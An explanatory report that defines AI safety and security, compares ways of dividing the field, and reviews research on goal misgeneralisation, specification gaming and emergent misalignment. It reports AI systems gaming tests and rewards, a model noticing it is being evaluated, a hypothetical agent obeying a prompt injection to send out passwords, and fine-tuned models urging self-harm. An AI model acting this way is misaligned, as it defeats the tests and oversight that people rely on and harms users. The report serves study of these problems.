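# What AI safety is and how it differs from security

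## What do safety and security mean?

AI safety is a field of research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The harms range from a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to a future system that nobody can bring back under control. Researchers commonly divide the field into alignment (making a system pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (explaining what happens inside it), robustness (keeping its behaviour reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile) and governance (the laws, standards and company rules for AI). AI security is a related practice, rooted in computer security, that defends AI systems against attackers.

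Many people treat "safety" and "security" as synonyms, and German has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that confusing the two makes it harder to match the remedy to the risk. Engineers had settled meanings for both words before AI, and those meanings are the best place to start, after a little background on machine learning.

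### Models, training and agents

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into the label "stop sign". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but most AI models learn from examples. What they learn is stored in their *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the model affects the next. *Training* is the process that sets those numbers. For example, a model with one weight, w, might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w. If w is 2 and a 10-kilometre trip cost 30 euros, the model predicts 20 euros, which is too low, so the training program raises w a little and moves on to the next trip. If fares are about 3 euros a kilometre, w ends up near 3. Training a large language model, which works with text, involves the same kind of correction to billions of weights.

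The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training for current systems. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for use. In one post-training method, *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, which is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score can come from people's ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

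Developers therefore choose the examples and the scoring rule. Much of AI safety starts from the fact that they don't choose the individual weights, and that nobody can tell what the model will do next by reading those billions of numbers.

Developers usually surround a model with other software before releasing it to the public, such as a chat window, web access and a filter that blocks harmful content. The model and this software together make up an AI *system*. An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. An agent can book a flight instead of just explaining how to, as a chatbot would, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. An *evaluation* is a systematic test, before or after release, of what a model or system can do, how it behaves or how easily it breaks. Bengio and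 colleagues warn that results from before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

### Safety

Safety engineers use "safety" to mean that the risk of harm is acceptable, not that nothing can go wrong. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a joint guide for people who write technical standards. An early edition (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The third edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and notes that tolerable and acceptable mean the same thing. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

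Both the likelihood and the severity of harm matter. Suppose that one fault in a delivery robot scratches a door frame on one trip in a hundred, and another knocks somebody down a flight of stairs on one trip in a million. The scratch is ten thousand times as likely, but an engineer may still fix the other fault first. The definition of risk doesn't specify how to combine likelihood and severity, though multiplying them is common.

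ISO/IEC tie what counts as "unacceptable" risk to the values of a society at a given time and to the setting in which people use the product. For example, an employer can train staff on a dangerous machine and make them wear protective equipment, but people using a product in a kitchen may have neither training nor equipment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) adds that no universal threshold exists, since each industry makes its own value judgement about the risk it will accept. The paper describes the dominant definition in safety science and acknowledges that the field has others.

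Whether an AI model is safe depends on who will use it and for what. A language model that invents one fact in fifty may be tolerable as a source of ideas for a birthday speech but intolerable as a source of drug doses, even though its weights are the same in both cases. Unlike the maker of a power drill, the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list most of its uses.

The engineers' definition also covers more than accidents during correct use. ISO/IEC require standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. A patient who treats a general chatbot as a doctor fits the description. (In debates about AI, "misuse" normally has the narrower meaning of deliberately using a system to cause harm, and this report uses it that way from here on.) When a risk is too high, the guide sets an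 order of remedies: change the design, then add guards, then inform the user. Guards come second because they can fail or people can defeat them, and information comes last because people may ignore it. For a chatbot, this would roughly mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then filtering the answers, and only then printing a warning under the chat window.

Traditional safety engineering dealt mostly with direct and often physical damage, but writers on AI have since stretched the word "safety" to cover much more, as Fearnley and Habli document.

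### Security

Security is protection against deliberate attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *information security* as the protection of information from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Risk has to be assessed differently when there is an attacker. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter, argues that probability, and with it the safety engineer's formula, does not belong in security. For example, a camera might misread only one picture in a million. That is an excellent rate when pictures turn up by chance, but an attacker who has found the one picture can show it every time, and the camera will then fail 100 per cent of the time. The argument goes a little far, since a defender still has to judge which attacks are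 likely enough to be worth paying to prevent, but a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs does not help with that judgment.

*Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can obtain the information. A hospital might train a model on patient records and then let outsiders query it. NIST (2025) warns that hostile inputs can make a model reveal information hidden inside it, so an attacker could recover parts of the records without accessing the hospital's database. An attacker could also target the model's weights.

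The limits of authorisation are not always clear. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale "distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is also an ordinary training method, and it requires no break-in, only answers that a customer has permission to read. People disagree about whether such a campaign is an attack or a breach of the seller's terms.

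*Integrity* means that nobody can improperly alter information or force an AI system to produce the wrong output. NIST gives the example of small, deliberate changes to an image that lead a vision model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker can do this by changing what the camera sees, without altering the car's software.

*Availability* means users have timely and reliable access to the system. One AI threat to availability is the energy-latency attack, in which an attacker slows the service for other users by sending the model inputs that demand far more computation than usual. An attacker can do this without inside knowledge, just by submitting queries.

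### One message, two kinds of trouble

Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, or an eavesdropper, Eve, may change it on purpose. Alice can guard against noise by attaching a *checksum*, a short number that she calculates from the message and that Bob can calculate again.

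Their example uses a kind of checksum called a CRC. The one that Braden, Borman and Partridge (1988), in *Computing the Internet Checksum*, describe for internet traffic is easier to work by hand. Let the message be "PAY 10". Computers store each character as a number: P is 80, A is 65, Y is 89, the space is 32, 1 is 49 and 0 is 48. Alice takes the characters in pairs and turns each pair into one number, 256 times the first plus the second:

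- "PA" gives 256 × 80 + 65 = 20,545
- "Y" and the space give 256 × 89 + 32 = 22,816
- "10" gives 256 × 49 + 48 = 12,592

The three add up to 55,953. Alice subtracts this from 65,535, the largest number that fits in 16 binary digits, and sends the remainder, 9,582, as the checksum. Bob adds the pairs and the checksum. If the total is over 65,535, he subtracts 65,535. If the message is intact, the result is 65,535.

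| What Bob receives | Sum of the pairs | Checksum | Bob's total | Bob's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAY 10, intact | 55,953 | 9,582 | 65,535 | accept |
| PAY 30, after noise | 56,465 | 9,582 | 66,047, reduced to 512 | reject |
| PAY 90, from Eve | 58,001 | 7,534 | 65,535 | accept |

In the second row, noise has flipped one binary digit and turned the 1 into a 3. The checksum no longer matches, so Bob asks Alice to resend the message. The check would miss some accidental errors, for example if noise added 512 to one pair and subtracted 512 from another, but that would take a coincidence. Eve doesn't have to rely on coincidence, because the method for calculating the checksum is public. She writes "PAY 90", calculates the matching checksum, 7,534, and sends both.

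The remedy is a *message authentication code*, a checksum that depends on a secret key which only Alice and Bob hold. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* glossary entry, it detects both accidental and intentional changes. A toy version shows why the key matters. Alice and Bob secretly pick two whole numbers between 0 and 100 at random, say 37 and 58. To protect the amount 10, Alice computes 37 × 10 + 58 = 428, divides by 101 and sends the remainder, 24, with the message. If noise turns the 10 into a 30, Bob calculates 57 instead of 24 and rejects the message. If Eve wants to send 90, she needs the code 55, but she can't work it out because 101 pairs of secret numbers would turn 10 into 24, and each pair gives a different code for 90. She can only guess, with one chance in 101 of being right. Alice and Bob can use this toy key for only one message, since two would let Eve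 solve for the secret numbers. Real codes are much longer, and their keys can be used repeatedly.

Good security does not always ensure safety. The keyed code stopped both the noise and Eve, but it protects only against changes to the message on its way from Alice to Bob. If Alice meant to pay 1 and typed 10, the code on her message is valid and the money goes out. AI systems also lack some of the guarantees available in cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, whereas NIST finds no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning methods. Developers adopt many defences for AI systems because they appear to work.

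### Safe but insecure, secure but unsafe

Lin and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems in which safety and security diverge. The first is a self-driving car that is safe under normal conditions. It detects its surroundings well, handles sudden downpours and hardly ever crashes, but it has a flaw that lets a stranger take control of the brakes remotely. Years of good accident statistics would not reveal the flaw, because they come from roads on which nobody tried to exploit it.

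The second is a medical system that nobody can break into. The patient records stay private and the model is the one the hospital approved. But the model has a bias from its training data, so it might, for example, miss a disease more often in groups of patients who were rare in that data. Testing the hospital's defences would not reveal this bias, because no intruder caused it. To find it, somebody has to compare the model's diagnoses with what was actually wrong with the patients.

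The two terms are less clear-cut when applied to AI as a whole. As a working definition, AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but researchers disagree about how broad it should be. Lin and colleagues limit "safety" to unintended harm, while Bengio and colleagues call a system safe only if it is also unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse. AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their weights against deliberate attack.

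## Why is AI safety divided into alignment, interpretability, robustness and governance?

The four-part division is a convention with unclear boundaries. No official body maintains it, and the best-known overviews of the field use other headings or arrange these ones differently. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) began tracking AI safety papers, its staff found no authoritative definition of the field and had to write their own. Researchers have divided the field differently because they had different purposes, such as planning experiments, counting papers or informing governments. The four parts are still worth distinguishing because each deals with failures that the others can miss.

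### How researchers have divided the field

An early scheme grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, urged researchers to make AI beneficial as well as capable, and split the computer science involved into four areas. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its formal requirements. *Validity* means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements doesn't behave in ways people don't want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. *Security* means preventing manipulation by unauthorised people, and *control* means that humans can still correct the system once it is running. Russell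 and colleagues treated law, ethics and economics as separate research priorities.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, narrowed the subject to accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they wanted problems that people could already run experiments on. They picked five and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot:

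- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to tell rubbish from lost property, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
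- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

Security went into a list of related topics, along with privacy, fairness, abuse, policy and transparency (understanding what complicated models are doing).

The AI company DeepMind sorted such problems by cause. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small games in which an agent receives a reward while the researchers keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that includes how safely it behaves. They called it a *robustness* problem when the agent does badly even though the reward and the hidden score agree, and a *specification* problem when the reward leaves out something the hidden score counts. In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind added a third category, *assurance*, for monitoring and controlling systems in use.

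*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used those headings as one source for a count of research papers. The report, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers robustness, interpretability and *reward learning*, in which a model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. A keyword search led to eight groups of papers that cite one another, 15,197 papers in all. About 6,200 were in the robustness groups, 5,000 in interpretability and 4,000 in reward learning, though every group included some papers on other subjects. Toner and Acharya chose keywords partly for practical reasons, leaving out "distributional shift", for example, because researchers throughout machine learning use the phrase. CSET calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and does not present the three areas as a complete list.

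Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for machine-learning researchers looking for problems to work on. They group the problems into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the system's surroundings). Systemic safety includes using machine learning to patch insecure code and detect cyberattacks. They call policy and governance integral to safe deployment, but focus on technical work because they expected mostly technical readers.

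Hendrycks and colleagues treat alignment as one part of safety, while Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, use it as the umbrella term. Their survey lists robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as properties that an aligned system should have. They divide the work into learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift, assurance (which includes interpretability) and governance. These form a cycle in which developers train a system, test and govern it, and use what they learn to set the requirements for the next round of training. The cycle includes governance because testing alone cannot account for everything that happens in the real world.

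*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups research roughly by stage of a system's life rather than by technical problem. Its areas are risk assessment, development, and control after release. Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and five other researchers drafted it, and more than 100 conference participants discussed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added societal resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Both editions exclude policy research.

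The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is meant to inform policymakers, sorts harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and a possible loss of control, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

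The table matches these schemes to the four parts, with an extra column for security. The match is rough, particularly in the last two rows, because a stage of a system's life or a kind of harm can involve several of the four parts.

| Scheme | Alignment | Interpretability | Robustness | Governance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | validity, control | no match | verification | separate priority | one of the four areas |
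| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight | related topic | safe exploration, distributional shift | related topic | related topic |
| DeepMind, 2018 | specification | part of assurance | robustness | no match | hostile inputs, under robustness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | alignment | part of monitoring | robustness | left out | spread over robustness, monitoring and systemic safety |
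| Toner and Acharya, 2022 | reward learning | interpretability | robustness | left out | attacks on models, under robustness |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | the whole scheme | property of an aligned system; part of assurance | property of an aligned system | one of the four areas | attacks on models, under robustness |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | mainly development | no area of its own | mainly development | left out | spread over assessment and development |
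| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | malfunctions | no match | malfunctions | systemic risks, in part | malicious use, in part |

Schemes for dividing AI safety have placed security differently. Russell and colleagues made it one of their four areas, but in 2016 Amodei and colleagues treated it as a separate, related field. Most later technical schemes again included attacks on the model itself, as part of robustness.

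Russell and colleagues included law and policy alongside their four technical areas, and Ji and colleagues made governance one of their own four. The other technical schemes set governance aside or left it out, though the researchers behind them may still have thought rules important. Toner and Acharya took "AI safety" to refer mainly to technical research, as they saw most people doing, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. No row has exactly the four familiar headings. Toner and Acharya's is the closest, and would match if reward learning were widened into alignment and governance were added.

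### Four questions about one agent

Each of the four parts addresses a different question about an AI system. Alignment concerns whether the system pursues what people intend, interpretability concerns what happens inside the model, and robustness concerns whether the system works reliably under unusual or hostile inputs. Governance covers who may build and use the system, under what rules, and who is accountable for any harm it causes.

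A made-up case shows why one question is not enough. Programmers at an online shopping company have written *tests*, short programs that run part of the shop's software and compare the result with the right answer. One test checks that a 20 per cent discount on a 50-euro order gives a price of 40 euros. That test and a few others are failing, so a manager tells an AI agent to make them pass. The agent can read and change all the company's code.

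The agent could add a line to the software that sets the price to 40 euros whenever the order is 50 euros and the discount is 20 per cent. The test would then pass, but a customer with a 60-euro order would still pay the wrong price. This is what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, an easy solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. It is an alignment failure because the manager asked for passing tests but wanted a working shop. Trying the agent on strange or hostile inputs would not uncover the failure, because the agent cheats on ordinary ones. Somebody has to compare what the agent did with what the manager wanted, for example by running extra tests the agent has never seen.

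Suppose the company does this and the agent passes the extra tests too. The agent may repair code properly, or it may detect signs of testing and take shortcuts when those signs are missing. The code from the trial would look the same in both cases, so checking it more carefully would not show which is true. Interpretability researchers would look inside the model for a computation that detects tests and changes what the agent does next.

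A similar problem has already undermined real evaluations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The researchers could read these remarks in the model's output, but if it had made none, they would have had to examine its internals.

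Now take an agent that repairs code properly whether or not anyone is testing it. It reads a file from an outside supplier in which an attacker has hidden a sentence telling AI agents to send the company's passwords to a certain address. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. The agent may do what the manager wants with every normal file and still obey the hidden sentence. Trials on the company's own code would not reveal this weakness, since nobody has tampered with that code, and looking inside the model while it does ordinary work might not reveal it either. To test for robustness, the company has to give the agent hostile files. It should also try harmless but unusual ones, such as code in an old programming language that was rare in the training data.

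Even an agent that passes all these checks can do harm. One of the failing tests checks that the shop deletes customers' data on request, as the law requires. The manager, in a hurry, tells the agent to remove the test. The agent does what its user intends, nothing is hidden inside the model and no attacker is involved, but the shop keeps data it should delete. A company rule that a second person must approve any change to the tests could prevent this, and a record of who ordered the change would show who was responsible. The companion report to the 2026 consensus recommends such practices for agents, including auditable records, human oversight and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

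### Where the parts overlap

The example separates the four parts more neatly than real work does. If the company stops the agent from changing the tests, it serves alignment by blocking one form of reward hacking, robustness by limiting what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent, and governance by setting a rule about who may change what. The divisions also depend on the definition of alignment. Ji and colleagues expect an aligned system to respect society's norms as well as its user's wishes, so they could count the deleted privacy test as an alignment failure.

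Reward hacking is usually classed as an alignment problem, but Hendrycks and colleagues show that it is also a robustness problem. Suppose one model learns to score answers and another is trained to get high scores. Training pushes the second model to exploit any errors in the scoring, much as an attacker would, so the scoring model has to withstand that pressure. Distribution shift is also hard to classify. DeepMind put it under robustness, while Ji and colleagues make it a separate area within alignment, where they ask whether a system keeps its intended goals, as well as its skills, in new conditions.

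Some classifications depend on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, the 2025 Singapore Consensus puts a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons in different categories depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system. Governance is also hard to classify. ETO's definition includes research on governance measures that affect a system's performance or side effects, but mostly excludes research on public policy. People also disagree about whether bias and catastrophic risk belong in the same field.

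### What experts would work on first

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical work deserves priority. They divided this work much more finely, into 105 areas in 20 categories. Interpretability and robustness are each a category, alignment is spread over several, and they left governance out to keep the survey technical. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them, about 10 per cent, rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

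The respondents chose areas they knew and rated each from 1 to 5 on two counts. *Importance* was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. *Tractability* was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

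| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
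| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of this work is measuring what a model can do before it does damage. The four-part division has no separate heading for measurement, although all four parts rely on it.

The exact order means little with so few raters. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have come third. The sixth area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, scored 18.59 from 16 raters, which is better evidence of broad support. The respondents may also have favoured their own specialities, since they chose which areas to rate.

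The scoring also disadvantages large projects. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance, the same as testing for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other security areas show the same pattern, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger budgets and more than two years.

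## Will an AI system pursue the intended goal in a new situation?

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model's weights, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This can go wrong in two ways. The scoring rule may reward something other than what the developers want, which leads to reward hacking, as with the agent that wrote code for a single 50-euro order. Alternatively, the scoring rule may be right, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score in training. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, and it stays hidden until the system meets a situation in which the two goals call for different actions. (A "goal" here is whatever a system's behaviour appears to aim at. The word doesn't imply that the system wants anything.)

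*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation by how well the system scores under the rule used to train it. A system that hacks its reward scores highly while doing something its developers dislike, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores badly in the new situation. Correcting the scoring rule can therefore fix reward hacking but not goal misgeneralisation, which calls for different training examples or a different way of learning from them.

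### When the score is wrong

Human judgement can be an unreliable way to score an AI system's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Automatic tests have loopholes too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on training a language model, describes agents that were rewarded for repairing faulty software if it passed its tests. Some agents downloaded a later version that already contained the fix, so they passed without working out the repair. The developers added training data to discourage this and used a separate "hack agent" to look for loopholes in the training tasks. They closed the loopholes it found and ran it again until it found none. This method can't close loopholes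 the hack agent misses.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for specification gaming in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model handles customer service and must send each customer a link for rating its work. It games the rating if it withholds the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones. Every leading model they tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most settings.

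They also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent, so a model that had cheated in 10 per cent of cases would cheat in 13 to 27 per cent after the training. The average rise was much larger in coding settings (301 per cent) than elsewhere (43 per cent), perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding tasks. Telling models not to exploit a loophole, or letting them give up on a task, reduced gaming but did not end it.

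Newer models cheat as well. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, this estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Agents can also cheat without misunderstanding the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from a research institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even as they mention it in their written reasoning.

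### When the score is right: CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The experiment is tiny by today's standards. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

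The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with the screen image as its only input. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent in levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

Some arithmetic shows why training had not prevented this. Suppose two agents play 100 levels without ever getting killed or stuck, and one always goes to the coin while the other always goes to the wall.

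| Coin's position in training | Points for "reach the coin" | Points for "reach the wall" |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall in all 100 levels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moved in 2 of the 100 levels | 1,000 | at least 980 |

The two scores in the first row are identical, so the score cannot steer the weights towards pursuing the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity".

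Something else must then decide between the goals. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified case in which a model picks from a few fixed behaviours, and training changes only how often it picks each one. The push that training gives a behaviour is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a new agent heads for the coin 10 per cent of the time, heads for the wall 20 per cent of the time and flounders for the other 70 per cent. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, so that the average reward is 0.3:

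- coin: 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07
- wall: 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14
- floundering: 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21

As training continues, the agent stops moving aimlessly and increasingly favors the wall over the coin, although both earn the same reward. A goal that is easy to stumble on early therefore has an advantage. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to often be easier to learn than the intended one, for example because they depend on simpler visual features.

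If the coin is moved in 2 of the 100 levels, the agent that goes to the wall loses at most 20 of the 1,000 points, and less if it runs into the coin on the way. In the simplified model, even this small loss eventually drives the wrong goal's probability to zero. The real agents behaved similarly. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere.

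A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. As they widened the area around that corner where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on the location until the area was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary. In CoinRun this is obvious once somebody has pointed it out, but a general-purpose model could learn many more substitutes for the intended goal.

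Success rates alone may not reveal whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin still hits it often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a simple baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The 3.63-point gap may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to know which wrong goal an agent has learned. In ordinary levels, an agent that aims to go right behaves the same as one that aims to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so "go right" describes its goal better than "reach the wall".

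Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a rule without any goal. If the first is higher and the agent scores badly, they call it goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for an agent that had got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The distinction matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

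Behaviour in new situations can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. They used each agent's choices in some pairs to predict which object it would choose more often in the others, and were right about 90 per cent of the time. Preferences from the first stage persisted after a second stage that rewarded something else, which suggests that checking only the last stage of training can miss a cause of later behaviour.

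Barzdukas and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and taught the model to play two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. At first the model used each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. They built the failure in on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise naturally.

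### Narrow training with broad effects

Training rewarded the right thing in CoinRun, but other experiments train a language model to do something bad in one narrow area and look at how far the effect spreads. They use *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

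How often the answers are misaligned depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected because the results were interesting, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, the same model described a confrontation at gunpoint. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on these sentences and 23.1 points on a test of deception.

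The effect was much less reliable in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, each on secure and on insecure code, then repeated the training with different random choices. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse after the insecure code both times. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment also tended to appear late. On average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the effect showed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. Stopping early may not remove the cause, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in Schreiber and Goldstein's own results, it eliminated the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another. The same paper cites work in which three common remedies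 reduced misalignment but also hid some of it, which returned when a prompt contained certain cues.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle as well. A difference in answer length in the training data accounted for much of why a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once. With the lengths evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Domingues and colleagues tried to rule out such accidents. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning in itself and the wording of the test questions can't explain the effect. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment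 often misbehaved in different ways, so the rate alone is of little use for predicting what a particular model will do. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and training set only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second seed can change the result considerably.

### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

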